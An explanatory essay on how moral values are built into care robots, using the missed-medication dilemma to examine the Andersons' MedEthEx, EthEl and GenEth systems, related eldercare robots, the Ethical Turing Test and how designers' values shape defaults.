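# Cross-cultural variation in moral values and the ethics built into care robots

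## Care robots, machine ethics and the medication dilemma

Care robots help look after patients or older people by lifting them, monitoring them, reminding them of things or keeping them company. This work affects things people consider morally important, including their health, their independence, their privacy and their family's role in their lives. These values often conflict. For example, a robot that alerts a nurse whenever someone skips a tablet protects that person's health but reduces their control over their own body, while withholding the alert preserves their control but puts their health at risk. Societies rank such values differently, and so do individuals within a society, including the engineers and ethicists who decide how a robot behaves. This disagreement is a problem for machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways.

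### What care robots do, and how common they are

*Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 248 publications, divides the robots roughly into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift. Socially assistive robots talk with people, entertain them or put them in touch with each other. Examples in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) include RIBA, which moves patients from one place to another, and My Spoon, which feeds people who need help eating.

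Other machines are used more for reminders. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a university laboratory's trial in Durham, New Hampshire, where a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 leads a man with dementia through his exercises several times a day. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water, and gives the couple medication reminders. In South Korea, Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports, local authorities give older people who live alone Hyodol, a soft doll that acts like a grandchild. It uses ChatGPT to chat and reminds its owner about meals and medicine. A resident of a care home in Wuzhen, in eastern China, told Chen (2026), in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, that robots can bring meals and medicines and take over many of the staff's tasks. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large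 is China's companion robot market?*, watched robots lead tai chi and play Chinese chess in a Shenzhen nursing home. Both Chinese articles come from state outlets with an interest in showing the technology favourably, so they are better evidence that such machines exist than that they are common.

How common care robots are depends heavily on what one counts. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, registered only 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024, compared with some 20.1 million sales of consumer service robots of all kinds (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, 2025). But Hyodol's maker says around 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea alone. Selling that many would take 27 years at 536 a year, so the federation probably leaves the dolls out or puts them in another category.

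Japan has better figures for institutions. The national survey of care providers in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026) found monitoring devices in 47.2% of residential and overnight facilities in autumn 2025, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022. These are mostly sensors, which few people would call robots. Only 15.8% of the facilities had devices for transferring people between bed and chair, and 2.9% had communication devices. Nearly one in five providers that had brought in transfer or communication devices no longer used them, compared with fewer than one in fifty for monitoring devices.

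Governments want to go further. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that in October a South Korean health ministry official promised a step-by-step move from pilot projects to the supply of care robots, with public support such as vouchers. But ABC News describes home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as still "mostly a pipe dream". In late 2026, sensors and talking companions are in ordinary use in some places, while mobile robots that bring tablets and check whether the person swallows them are found mainly in trials and showcase homes. The moral difficulty already arises with any device that can remind someone to take a tablet, notice a missed dose and report it.

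### How values get into a machine

A machine can reflect a moral value without any software that represents it. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) uses the term *implicit moral agent* for a device whose construction reflects certain values, such as safety. A pill dispenser that stays locked until the next dose is due would be an example, since the lock guards against overdose but the dispenser does not weigh that risk against anything else. An *explicit moral agent* takes in the morally relevant facts of a situation, represents the possible actions and chooses among them by moral criteria. Misselhorn compares it with a chess program, which represents the position on the board and looks for the most promising permissible move. The programmers of a strong chess program could not prescribe each move, because the program plays better than they do.

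Such a machine is an "agent" only in a limited sense. On Misselhorn's account, it has no consciousness or free will and cannot bear responsibility. It follows its norms without reflecting on them or challenging them. People therefore have to supply the norms, first of all the designers, meaning anyone who shapes the robot's behaviour before use: engineers, ethicists on the project, and the firm that sets the defaults.

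Researchers usually distinguish three methods of building ethics into a robot. In a *top-down* method, the designers write principles or rules into the software, which uses them to work out what to do in each case. In a *bottom-up* method, the software learns from examples, such as people's judgements about particular cases, without being given principles beforehand. In a *hybrid* method, the designers set a framework of values and the software learns to adapt it to the circumstances.

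Each approach has a known weakness. Pirni and colleagues observe that the more rules a robot has, the more likely it is that two of them will conflict, and that nobody can foresee every situation in which they might. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) point out that bottom-up learning includes no account of what ethical behaviour is, so nothing ensures that the robot learns to behave ethically. A robot that learns from overworked care workers, for example, may learn their shortcuts. Hybrid methods are meant to combine the strengths of both approaches, but it is difficult to join the parts without one undermining the other.

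None of these methods determines which values a robot is given. The Utilibot, for example, a top-down design by Christopher Cloos that Misselhorn discusses, is a home robot meant to promote one user's life, health and wellbeing. It estimates the effects of its actions from measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and body temperature. This is a kind of explicit moral reasoning, and it could help the user, since the robot might catch the early signs of a heart attack. But it also requires constant measurement of the user at home, and Misselhorn objects that the design does not consider privacy. The robot cannot take account of a value it does not measure, however much the user cares about it.

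### Principles, and a rival to them

Much of the work on care robots borrows its list of values from medical ethics. That list draws on an idea from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 of *prima facie duties*, obligations that hold unless a stronger obligation overrides them. Someone who has promised to meet a friend ought to go, but may break the promise to help the victim of an accident on the way. The promise is still an obligation, but helping the victim is a stronger one. Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty is stronger, because that takes judgement in each case.

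Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed such duties for medicine in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Their *four principles* are respect for autonomy (let people make their own informed decisions), nonmaleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). They too set no fixed order among the principles. When a patient misses a tablet, beneficence is a reason to remind them, and respect for autonomy is a reason to accept a refusal. Justice is also relevant, because a care worker who hurries to one resident leaves another waiting.

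Leineweber and colleagues reviewed the literature using the four principles plus *explicability* (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it). They sorted the findings by whether a robot promotes or violates a principle. Privacy, independence in daily life, social connection, and the fit between care and individual needs all appear on both sides. The reviewers deliberately did not weigh these findings against each other because, they argued, no accepted procedure for doing so exists. The principles help people identify what is at stake in a decision, but people still have to decide for themselves what matters most.

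*Care ethics* starts with the relationship between the people involved. Its supporters hold that morality is a practice of attending to a particular person, and that applying general rules to separate, independent individuals misses this. The political theorist Joan Tronto, whose work Pirni and colleagues take as their starting point, divides care into four phases: someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for it, someone does the work, and the person who receives the care responds, which is how the carer finds out whether the care was any good. (Tronto later added a fifth, "caring with", for what citizens of a democracy do together.) The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe has applied this scheme to the design of care robots.

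Attentiveness is hard for engineers to program. Pirni and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, give the design some direction while the relationship stays central. It is debatable whether this saves care ethics or turns it into another list of principles. Either way, the criticism from care ethics is sound, because a method that starts with a choice between a robot's possible actions skips the question of what is going on with the person.

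### The medication dilemma

The conflict is easiest to see in a small case that has become standard. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson derived it from the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The Andersons are pioneers of machine ethics, and their programs MedEthEx and GenEth learn rules from ethicists' judgements. Ramanayake and Nallur set the case in an assisted-living home and use it to test a robot with adjustable values.

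The robot reminds a resident when a medicine is due, and the resident can acknowledge or snooze the reminder. The robot can detect with good accuracy whether the resident then takes the medicine. It also records every exchange, and a care worker elsewhere reviews the record several times a week. On this occasion the resident snoozes the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can do one of three things.

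| Action | Value it serves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Report the missed dose to the care worker at once | Wellbeing, since someone can step in quickly | The resident loses the last word |
| Record the missed dose and reset the timer | Autonomy, since the resident's decision stands | The resident goes without, and the care worker may learn of it only days later |
| Remind the resident again | Something of both, since the resident can still refuse | It postpones the choice |

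Another reminder is probably sensible the first time a resident puts off a dose. But the resident can keep snoozing and acknowledging reminders indefinitely, so a robot that only reminds will eventually let them miss the dose, and at some point it has to decide whether to report this.

Ramanayake and Nallur score each action for autonomy on a scale from −1 to 1 so that their robot can compare them. Obeying an instruction scores 1, and merely recording the missed dose scores 0.5. Follow-up reminders score −0.1 each. Reporting to the care worker scores −0.7, the same as disobeying the resident, and only physical restraint scores lower, at −1. On this scale, seven reminders intrude as much as one report to the care worker. Many people would score these actions differently. A resident who likes knowing that the care worker is watching over her might not mind the report, but might find the seventh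 reminder unbearable.

The score for recording also depends on Ramanayake and Nallur's stated assumption that the resident meant to miss the dose. If the resident has dementia and forgot, there was no decision for the robot to respect by staying silent.

Ramanayake and Nallur distinguish three levels of medicine by the effect of a missed dose: a painkiller, where it does little harm; blood-pressure medication, where it can cause some health problems; and insulin, where it can be fatal. According to the expert opinion they list, the robot should give reminders about the painkiller for a while and then only record the missed dose, even if the resident has already missed two. For blood-pressure medication, it should report the missed dose after further reminders, or immediately if the resident has already missed two. For insulin, it should report as soon as the resident acknowledges a reminder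 but doesn't take the medicine. These judgements came from a single practitioner with more than ten years in care facilities.

Few people would dispute the two ends of that scale, although a painkiller is important to someone with advanced cancer. The blood-pressure tablet is a harder case. Missing one rarely matters, but regularly missing them can lead to a stroke. How many an adult may skip before someone else is told depends as much on values as on medicine.

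The case also simplifies life in a care home. Reporting the resident discloses private information as well as overriding her choice, but privacy is not scored separately. The robot can report only to a care worker, though in many families a daughter or son would expect to be told first. Someone trained in care ethics would begin by asking the resident why she is refusing the tablets, which may make her sick, but this is not one of the robot's three actions.

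Even if a manufacturer leaves out ethics software, the way a device responds to a missed dose still favours some values over others. A bedside device that beeps, waits ten minutes and resets its timer always leaves the decision to the resident, whether the medicine is insulin or a painkiller. A device that texts a nurse after every missed dose always puts health first. The engineer who wrote either program may have seen the choice as a matter of battery life or customer complaints.

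Even Ramanayake and Nallur's robot has such a default beneath its moral reasoning, a fixed rule to report whenever a resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. Much of the remaining software works out when to bend that rule. The makers of Hyodol handle reporting differently. Its users consent in advance to sharing certain recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain levels with their welfare workers, Geo News reports. This respects a choice the user made once, after which sharing is the default.

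Someone chose each of these defaults, perhaps a programmer, an ethicist on the project, the manager of a care home, or a firm in another country where everyone takes it for granted that the family knows about the tablets. The robot acts on their ranking of these values, which the resident may agree with or may never have heard of.

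## How ethicists' judgements become a robot's rule

To find out which duty should take priority when a patient refuses a tablet, researchers can ask ethicists what should happen in particular cases and have a program work out a rule that fits their answers. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen did this in 2006 with MedEthEx, which advises health workers. The Andersons later put its rule into a robot.

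### MedEthEx

MedEthEx deals with a single kind of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the worker can either talk to the patient again to try to change their mind or accept the refusal as final. The program takes account of nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, but not justice.

A trainer with knowledge of ethics scores each action on each of these duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong satisfaction. The trainer also judges which action is right.

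In two of the training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. In training case 1 he refuses out of an irrational fear of medicines, so his decision is less than fully autonomous, and the trainer's verdict is to try again. In training case 2 he refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs. This decision counts as fully autonomous, and the verdict is to accept it. The test case is a patient with the same religious beliefs who risks only mild complications. Each cell in the table gives the score for trying again, followed by the score for accepting.

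| Case | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training case 1: irrational fear, death likely | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
| Training case 2: religious belief, death likely | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −2 / +2 | Accept |
| Test case: religious belief, mild complications likely | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −2 / +2 | For the program to decide |

The program learns by *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It uses only the differences between the two actions' scores. Each verdict provides a positive case (the right action compared with the wrong one) and a negative case (the same comparison reversed). The program starts with a rule that makes every action preferable to every other, and so covers all the positive and negative cases. It then makes the rule more specific by requiring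 larger differences. If that excludes a positive case, it adds an alternative clause to cover it. It stops when the rule covers every positive case and no negative one.

In training case 1, trying again scores 4 higher than accepting on nonmaleficence, 4 higher on beneficence and 2 lower on autonomy. One condition is enough to distinguish this from the same comparison with the signs reversed, and the program learns that an action is preferable if its nonmaleficence score is at least 1 higher.

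Training case 2 does not fit that rule, because accepting the refusal is right even though it scores 4 lower on nonmaleficence. The two cases differ only on autonomy, where the gap has grown from 2 to 4, so the new rule has to use autonomy. Under the new rule, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 higher on nonmaleficence and less than 4 lower on autonomy, or if it is at least 3 higher on autonomy. In the test case, trying again is 2 higher on nonmaleficence but 4 lower on autonomy, so it meets neither condition. Accepting is 4 higher on autonomy, which meets the second condition, so the program advises the health worker to accept the refusal.

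There are only 18 possible combinations in this dilemma: two levels of autonomy (full or less than full), three of harm and three of lost benefit. A handful of training cases was enough for a rule that covers them all. Under the final rule, one action is preferable to another if any of the following holds:

- it is at least 3 higher on autonomy;
- it is at least 1 higher on nonmaleficence and no more than 2 lower on autonomy;
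- it is at least 3 higher on beneficence and no more than 2 lower on autonomy;
- it is no more than 1 lower on nonmaleficence, no more than 3 lower on beneficence and no more than 1 lower on autonomy.

Under the principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or lose the patient a large benefit. The worker would try again in 7 of the 18 combinations and accept the refusal in the other 11. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in the verdicts. They had drawn those verdicts from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases, and they assumed that bioethicists agreed with them.

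Anderson and Anderson (2014) recall in *GenEth* a formal proof from their earlier work that the simpler method of giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores cannot capture how the duties interact. Two cases show why. In one, a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and the patient risks slight harm but no loss of benefit. Trying again is 2 higher on nonmaleficence and 2 lower on autonomy, and it is the right action, so nonmaleficence must weigh more than autonomy. In training case 2, trying again is 4 higher on nonmaleficence, 4 higher on beneficence and 4 lower on autonomy, and it is the wrong action, so autonomy must weigh more than the other two together. Both can hold only if beneficence has a negative weight, so that doing good counts against an action. In these verdicts, a fully autonomous refusal rules out trying again, whatever the scores on the other duties.

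### One verdict reversed

That veto comes from training case 2. Suppose, as a hypothetical the Andersons did not test, that the trainer had instead decided the health worker should try again to persuade the religious patient. A trainer could reasonably think so, since the man will probably die, another conversation would burden him little, and societies differ on how final a patient's refusal should be.

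The right action in training case 2 is now 4 higher on nonmaleficence, 4 higher on beneficence and 4 lower on autonomy. The rule from training case 1 requires only that nonmaleficence be at least 1 higher. It already covers the new verdict and still excludes both mirror images, so the program leaves it unchanged, with no condition on autonomy. In the test case, trying again is 2 higher on nonmaleficence, so the program advises the health worker to challenge a refusal that it would otherwise have told her to accept.

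Changing the verdict about a dying man has also changed the program's advice about a patient who risks only mild complications, although nobody asked the trainer about that patient. She may disagree with the new advice, perhaps because she thinks a likely death justifies a second conversation but a mild complication does not. If she entered the milder case with that verdict, the program would have to find a more specific rule. Until then, it applies its current rule.

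Both rules also meet the program's standard equally well, since each covers every positive case and no negative one. That standard measures how well a rule fits its trainer's verdicts, so it gives no reason to prefer one trainer to another.

### EthEl, from a conversation to a report

The Andersons next used the MedEthEx rule in EthEl (short for "ethical eldercare"), a prototype that reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that a patient has refused. They treated notifying the overseer as the counterpart of trying again. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American, describes how they programmed the rule into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk about it and e-mail the overseer. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to use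 an ethical principle to choose its actions.

The overseer enters five things about each medicine: when the patient should take it, how much harm could follow if the patient does not, how many hours that harm would take to develop, how much good the medicine could do, and how many hours it would take for that good to be lost. The robot uses these to calculate how the duty scores change over time. When a dose falls due, little is at stake, so the robot can let a patient who says "later" wait. As the hours pass, harm and lost benefit count for more, until reminding the patient becomes preferable to not reminding him. If he still refuses, notifying the overseer eventually becomes preferable to leaving him alone.

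Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine how a more capable EthEl would behave. A resident deep in conversation puts off a medicine meant to keep him comfortable, and the robot accepts this. The robot comes back later, because a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the medicine. When the resident ignores it, the robot explains why it cannot accept another postponement, gets no answer and tells a nurse.

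This behaviour is sensible, and better than a fixed timer. But the overseer supplies all five inputs, and how much good a medicine does depends partly on what the patient wants from it. Someone who would rather be alert than free of pain may put a low value on a strong painkiller, and the robot has no field for recording that preference.

A bigger problem with the step from MedEthEx to EthEl is that notifying brings in someone else, while trying again keeps the matter between the patient and the health worker. A person could favour a second conversation in all 18 combinations and still object to a robot that e-mails the doctor.

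The rule also changed along the way. *Robot Be Good* says the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This version drops the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* shows the change in a numerical version for medication reminders. Notifying is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on minimising harm or at least 3 higher on benefit, whatever the autonomy scores. Autonomy matters only in a third clause, for cases where neither condition holds.

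So MedEthEx would leave the religious patient in training case 2 alone, but under this rule the robot would report him. This version scores autonomy only from −1 to +1, which is too narrow to show that his refusal was freer than the frightened man's. Reporting him may still be right, because the doctor can accept the refusal and few people would want a robot to stay silent while a man died. But autonomy can no longer override the other duties, and a user of the robot would have no way of noticing this.

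### GenEth, where the cases supply the duties

In MedEthEx, the designers fixed the duties and the scale beforehand. GenEth, which the Andersons call a general ethical dilemma analyzer, starts without either. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and then enters cases. For each case, she names the ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, says how strongly each is present or absent, and identifies the action that a consensus of ethicists considers right. From these cases, the program infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the right action and to minimise any feature present in the wrong one.

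The main example in the GenEth paper is a car that could take control from its driver. The opening cases involve only collisions, staying in lane and respect for the driver's autonomy. The ethicist then enters a case in which the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the program adds two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. In a later case, with a bale of hay ahead and another vehicle close behind, the ethicist needs scores of −2 and +2, where −1 and +1 had been enough before. Six cases yield a rule with five clauses, one of which has the car curb speeding unless doing so would expose someone to harm.

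GenEth also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, either a verdict is wrong or the cases differ in some way that nobody has recorded. The ethicist has to correct the verdict, add a feature or use a finer scale. Suppose she wants the robot to report one resident's missed blood-pressure tablet but not another's, and she has scored the two cases alike. She then realises that the second resident has already discussed her refusal with her daughter. The ethicist can add a feature for whether the family knows, and score later cases on it. A value that matters a great deal in some societies could enter a robot in this way, provided that somebody enters a case that involves it and the ethicist considers it relevant.

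The Andersons also suggest using the program to examine disagreements between ethicists. It can show whether they see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. This could be useful across cultures. Two ethicists may disagree over telling a daughter about a missed tablet because one doesn't regard the family's knowledge as a moral matter, because they differ over how private the missed tablet is, or because they agree on both points but rank privacy and family differently. Each kind of disagreement needs a different discussion. The program cannot settle any of them, and it needs a single verdict on each case before it can learn a rule.

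### The value-driven eldercare robot

The Andersons then worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute to give Nao more tasks. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) presents the system both in simulation and on a real robot. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient about medicine, engage a patient who has been immobile for some time, warn a patient that it will notify the overseer, notify the overseer, or look for something useful to do.

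*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how a care robot chooses its actions. The robot represents its situation as ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree uses these to score each action on seven duties: honouring commitments, staying ready for work, minimising harm to the patient, doing the patient good, minimising non-interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing long immobility. The robot then compares the actions in pairs, using a ten-clause rule learned from ethicists' verdicts, and performs the one that ranks highest.

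An example from slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, shows the easy case. Reminding the patient scores +1 on honouring commitments while every other action scores −1, and the robot gives the reminder. Liao and colleagues work through a harder one, in which the battery is full and the robot has given the reminder, but the patient has refused the medicine. The three highest-ranked actions have these scores (all three score 0 on the remaining duties):

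| Action | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Stay ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Notify the overseer | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Look for another task | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Warning the patient ranks above notifying the overseer because it violates the patient's autonomy less and the two actions are otherwise the same. Reminding the patient again ranks last of the six actions. If the patient does not respond well to the warning, the robot notifies the overseer.

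Notifying ranks above looking for another task because one clause favours an action that scores at least 1 higher on minimising harm. That action may score no more than 1 lower on honouring commitments, no more than 2 lower on doing good, and no lower on preventing immobility. For autonomy the limit is −4, the biggest difference the scale allows, so no loss of autonomy can stop an action that meets the other conditions. Changing that number could allow a loss of autonomy to rule out an action again.

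However, a veto would need information that the robot lacks. The robot can perceive that a patient has refused medication, but none of its ten perceptions covers the reason, so it couldn't tell the frightened man of MedEthEx from the religious one. A health worker using MedEthEx can ask the patient why he is refusing, but the robot doesn't ask, and no setting in its rule can make up for that.

According to Liao and colleagues, the project's ethicist used GenEth to develop the seven duties and also supplied the examples from which the decision tree learned its scores. The robot's rule therefore depends more on one person's judgement than the idea of learning from a consensus might suggest. The −2 for notifying, for example, reflects that ethicist's sense of how intrusive it is to tell a doctor, and it might be 0 in a family that expects the doctor to know everything.

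The method does make such judgements easy to find. The GenEth paper explains that anyone can trace a decision to the clause that produced it, and the clause to its training cases. Liao and colleagues added a way to turn the robot's choice into formal arguments that defeat one another, so that the robot can explain why it rejected an action. A critic in another country could read the clause about harm, find the case behind it and say which verdict she would have given.

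### A robot with a teacher

A group at the University of L'Aquila in Italy has developed a related approach in which the robot keeps learning from someone in the care home. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes a robot called Hal and its "ethical teacher", Robin, in two written case studies. Hal stores what it knows in *answer set programming*, a way of writing logical rules that allow for exceptions, because the program can treat a statement as false until it has evidence that it is true. When Hal's rules do not cover a situation, it asks Robin, and inductive logic programming turns Robin's answers into a new rule.

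In one case study, a resident called Carla asks Hal to fetch her some insulin from another resident, Dave. Robin asks whether Dave is diabetic, since taking his insulin could then harm him. From six annotated examples, Hal learns that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless it knows that the person is not diabetic. This is suitably cautious, because Hal won't take the insulin if it isn't sure. But if Hal knows that Dave is not diabetic, the rule gives it no reason to refuse, even though nobody has asked Dave for permission. The rule covers only harm, and not consent or property, because Robin's questions were about harm.

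The other case study takes place during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dave wants help getting to the bar for a coffee, and Hal learns from six more examples that it is unethical for a resident who has tested positive to go out. Later a resident called Sara asks for help getting to the gym. She tested positive two days earlier but has no symptoms. Hal refuses and explains why. Many people would agree with Hal. Others would want to know whether the gym was empty or how long Sara had already spent in her room, but the rule doesn't include either factor.

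The approach also allows for written codes of ethics. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a version from the same group for judging dialogues with customers, which starts with an ethical code and learns a new rule only where it lacks one. In the version that *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) outlines, the program begins with annotated cases and keeps learning afterwards. This would suit a care home, because the robot would pick up the norms of the place where it works. But two identical robots in two homes could end up with different rules because their teachers gave different answers. Dyoub and colleagues name the scarcity of training examples as a major difficulty, and while examples are few, each of the teacher's answers has a large effect on the rules.

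### The Ethical Turing Test

In the GenEth paper, Anderson and Anderson propose an Ethical Turing Test to judge whether a learned rule is a good one. The test puts the same dilemmas to the program and to ethicists, and the program passes if enough of its answers match the ethicists'. It adapts Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's.

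They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions in four areas: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) agreed with the program. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and there was no question on which a majority disagreed with it.

The result is weaker than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the program is bound to answer as its trainers did. These questions test whether other ethicists share the trainers' views, but not whether the rule carries over to new cases. Since the dilemmas offered two actions, someone answering at random would match the program about half the time. The Andersons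 expected a better score if they reworded the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might remove misunderstandings, but it might also steer the ethicists towards the features the program uses.

The most contested area was whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma. The Andersons reply that people are unlikely to leave such an ethically sensitive decision to a machine, and that agreement was clearer in the other three areas, including medication reminders. This is a fair defence of GenEth's rules for those three areas, but it defends EthEl less well, because EthEl's original rule came from the contested dilemma.

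Panels have stayed small. Ramanayake and Nallur, for example, had two ethicists assess the behaviour of their care robot in 2024. Panels of this size are weak evidence of what ethicists in general think, let alone patients. If 30% of the world's ethicists would reject the program's answer to some question, a majority of a randomly drawn panel of five would still accept it about five times out of six. Real panels are not drawn at random, either. Colleagues who trained on the same textbooks may agree because they share a tradition, and adding more of them would not test the answer any harder.

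The test could still be useful across cultures. Putting the same 28 questions to panels in Hartford, Seoul and Nairobi would show which answers they share, and GenEth could help to sort their disagreements into those about features, degrees and weights. But the test can only compare the answers it offers. An ethicist who thinks the robot should speak to the eldest son would have to pick "notify" or "do not notify", and the tally would count her as agreeing with people who meant something different by the same answer. Agreement among ethicists in three countries also would not show that the residents of care homes there agree with them.

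The Andersons reject the view that moral judgements hold only relative to a society or a person, but they also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. How much this rules out depends on which ethicists are asked. Five like-minded ethicists might approve of a robot reporting missed tablets, while a wider panel might be split, in which case the robot should not decide. But if the robot instead passes every missed dose to a nurse so that a human can decide, the resident has already lost the choice of keeping it to herself.

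## Where designers' values and backgrounds enter the design

Trainers built their moral views into MedEthEx through the verdicts they gave it. A care robot's designers make at least five other decisions that build in a moral view, often before any ethicist has judged a case. The table shows these six decisions for a resident who has refused her blood-pressure tablet.

| Decision | One possible answer | Another answer, and what it changes |
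|---|---|---|
| Which duties does the robot represent? | Preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy | The same three plus a duty to the family, so hiding the refusal from her daughter counts against an action |
| How finely does it score them? | She either accepts or refuses | Several degrees of refusal, so "not with breakfast" no longer scores the same as "never again" |
| Who supplies the verdicts? | A doctor, who treats strokes | Residents, who live with the side effects |
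| What does the robot do by default? | It records the missed dose | It reports the missed dose unless she objects |
| Who counts as the user? | The resident | The daughter who bought the robot, so the robot follows her instructions |
| Who receives the data? | The care worker | The care worker, the daughter and the manufacturer, so more people know about the refusal |

Designers who represent several duties may also rank them, as the European ACCOMPANY project did when it put the older user's autonomy first.

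How a robot respects autonomy depends on who counts as its user. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot gives its highest autonomy score to obeying an instruction. If the user is the resident and she has asked for peace, the robot obeys by leaving her alone, but if the user is her daughter, who has told it to make sure her mother takes a tablet, it obeys by reminding her mother again. The scoring software is the same in both cases, and a salesperson filling in an account form may be the one who chooses the user.

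Some of these decisions are hard to find afterwards. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes building software to steer a wheeled robot through corridors with people in them. The project's starting code gave a weight of −11.0 to keeping to one side while passing someone and 2.0 to getting closer to the destination. Landuyt concludes that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency, though this follows only if the two quantities are about the same size before weighting. The weights were constants in the program, so a care home could not change them without editing the source code. A programmer could just as easily hard-code the number of minutes a robot waits before it reports a refusal.

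Designers also inherit assumptions from their tools. In the simulator the project used, animated people were visible on the screen, but the robot's simulated sensors often didn't detect them. A robot could therefore pass its tests in a corridor without detecting the people in it. Landuyt had to write an extra program to give the navigation software their positions.

### What designers care about

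In *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, Cheon and Su (2016) looked for the values of humanoid robotics pioneers in an oral-history collection from the engineers' association IEEE. The collection holds interviews with more than 90 roboticists about their youth, careers and hopes for the field. Cheon and Su selected the 27 who had worked on at least one humanoid robot. Each of them coded the interviews separately, and then they compared their codes and agreed on themes.

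Cheon and Su found that the 27 roboticists they studied said very little about values or ethics. Most had trained as engineers, and 17 had come to robotics by chance or by gradually widening their research in another field. Only two had entered it early, through a doctorate in robotics. Many saw humanoids as a way to study how people move, speak and think. The values they did mention were safety, reliability, transparency and human dignity, and safety was by far the most common. They usually took safety to mean that the robot should not injure the people around it. Cheon and Su suggest that the roboticists' engineering background may explain why they mentioned so few values.

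The evidence for that is limited. People telling their life stories may leave out even strong moral views, and Cheon and Su acknowledge that the interviewers were collecting a history of the field. The study also had no comparison group of roboticists with different training. Still, the narrow meaning of safety matters for the medication dilemma. An engineer can build an arm that never bruises anyone without having an opinion about how many tablets a resident may skip. The robot's waiting time may then be whatever was convenient to program.

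In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) put the same questions about values to three groups: 743 US residents chosen to match the census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks, such as labelling data) and 175 people who work on AI. Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values, rated some of the values for particular AI systems, and said which value a product team should put first when two conflicted.

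On average, the AI practitioners rated the values as less important than the other groups did. They prioritised fairness more often than the US sample, which emphasised safety, privacy and performance. Among the public, women and black respondents rated the values as more important than other respondents did, and liberals prioritised fairness more than conservatives did.

In pilot tests for this survey, participants did not understand the words "non-maleficence" and "beneficence" well, so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". Non-maleficence and beneficence are two of the four principles that much of the work on care robots relies on. A designer who wants residents to rank the principles therefore has to put them in plainer words first, and the new wording can change the question. "Social good", for example, suggests benefits to society, while beneficence in medicine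 is mostly about doing good to the patient.

None of the systems in the survey was a robot. The closest was software that predicts whether a clinic's patients have a disease and adjusts their treatment. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners who build AI agents, points out that the survey recorded people's choices but not their reasoning. Two designers might both put safety ahead of autonomy, but for different reasons. One who distrusts machines might have the robot call a nurse early, while one who distrusts patients might have it keep reminding the patient.

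### Evidence across countries

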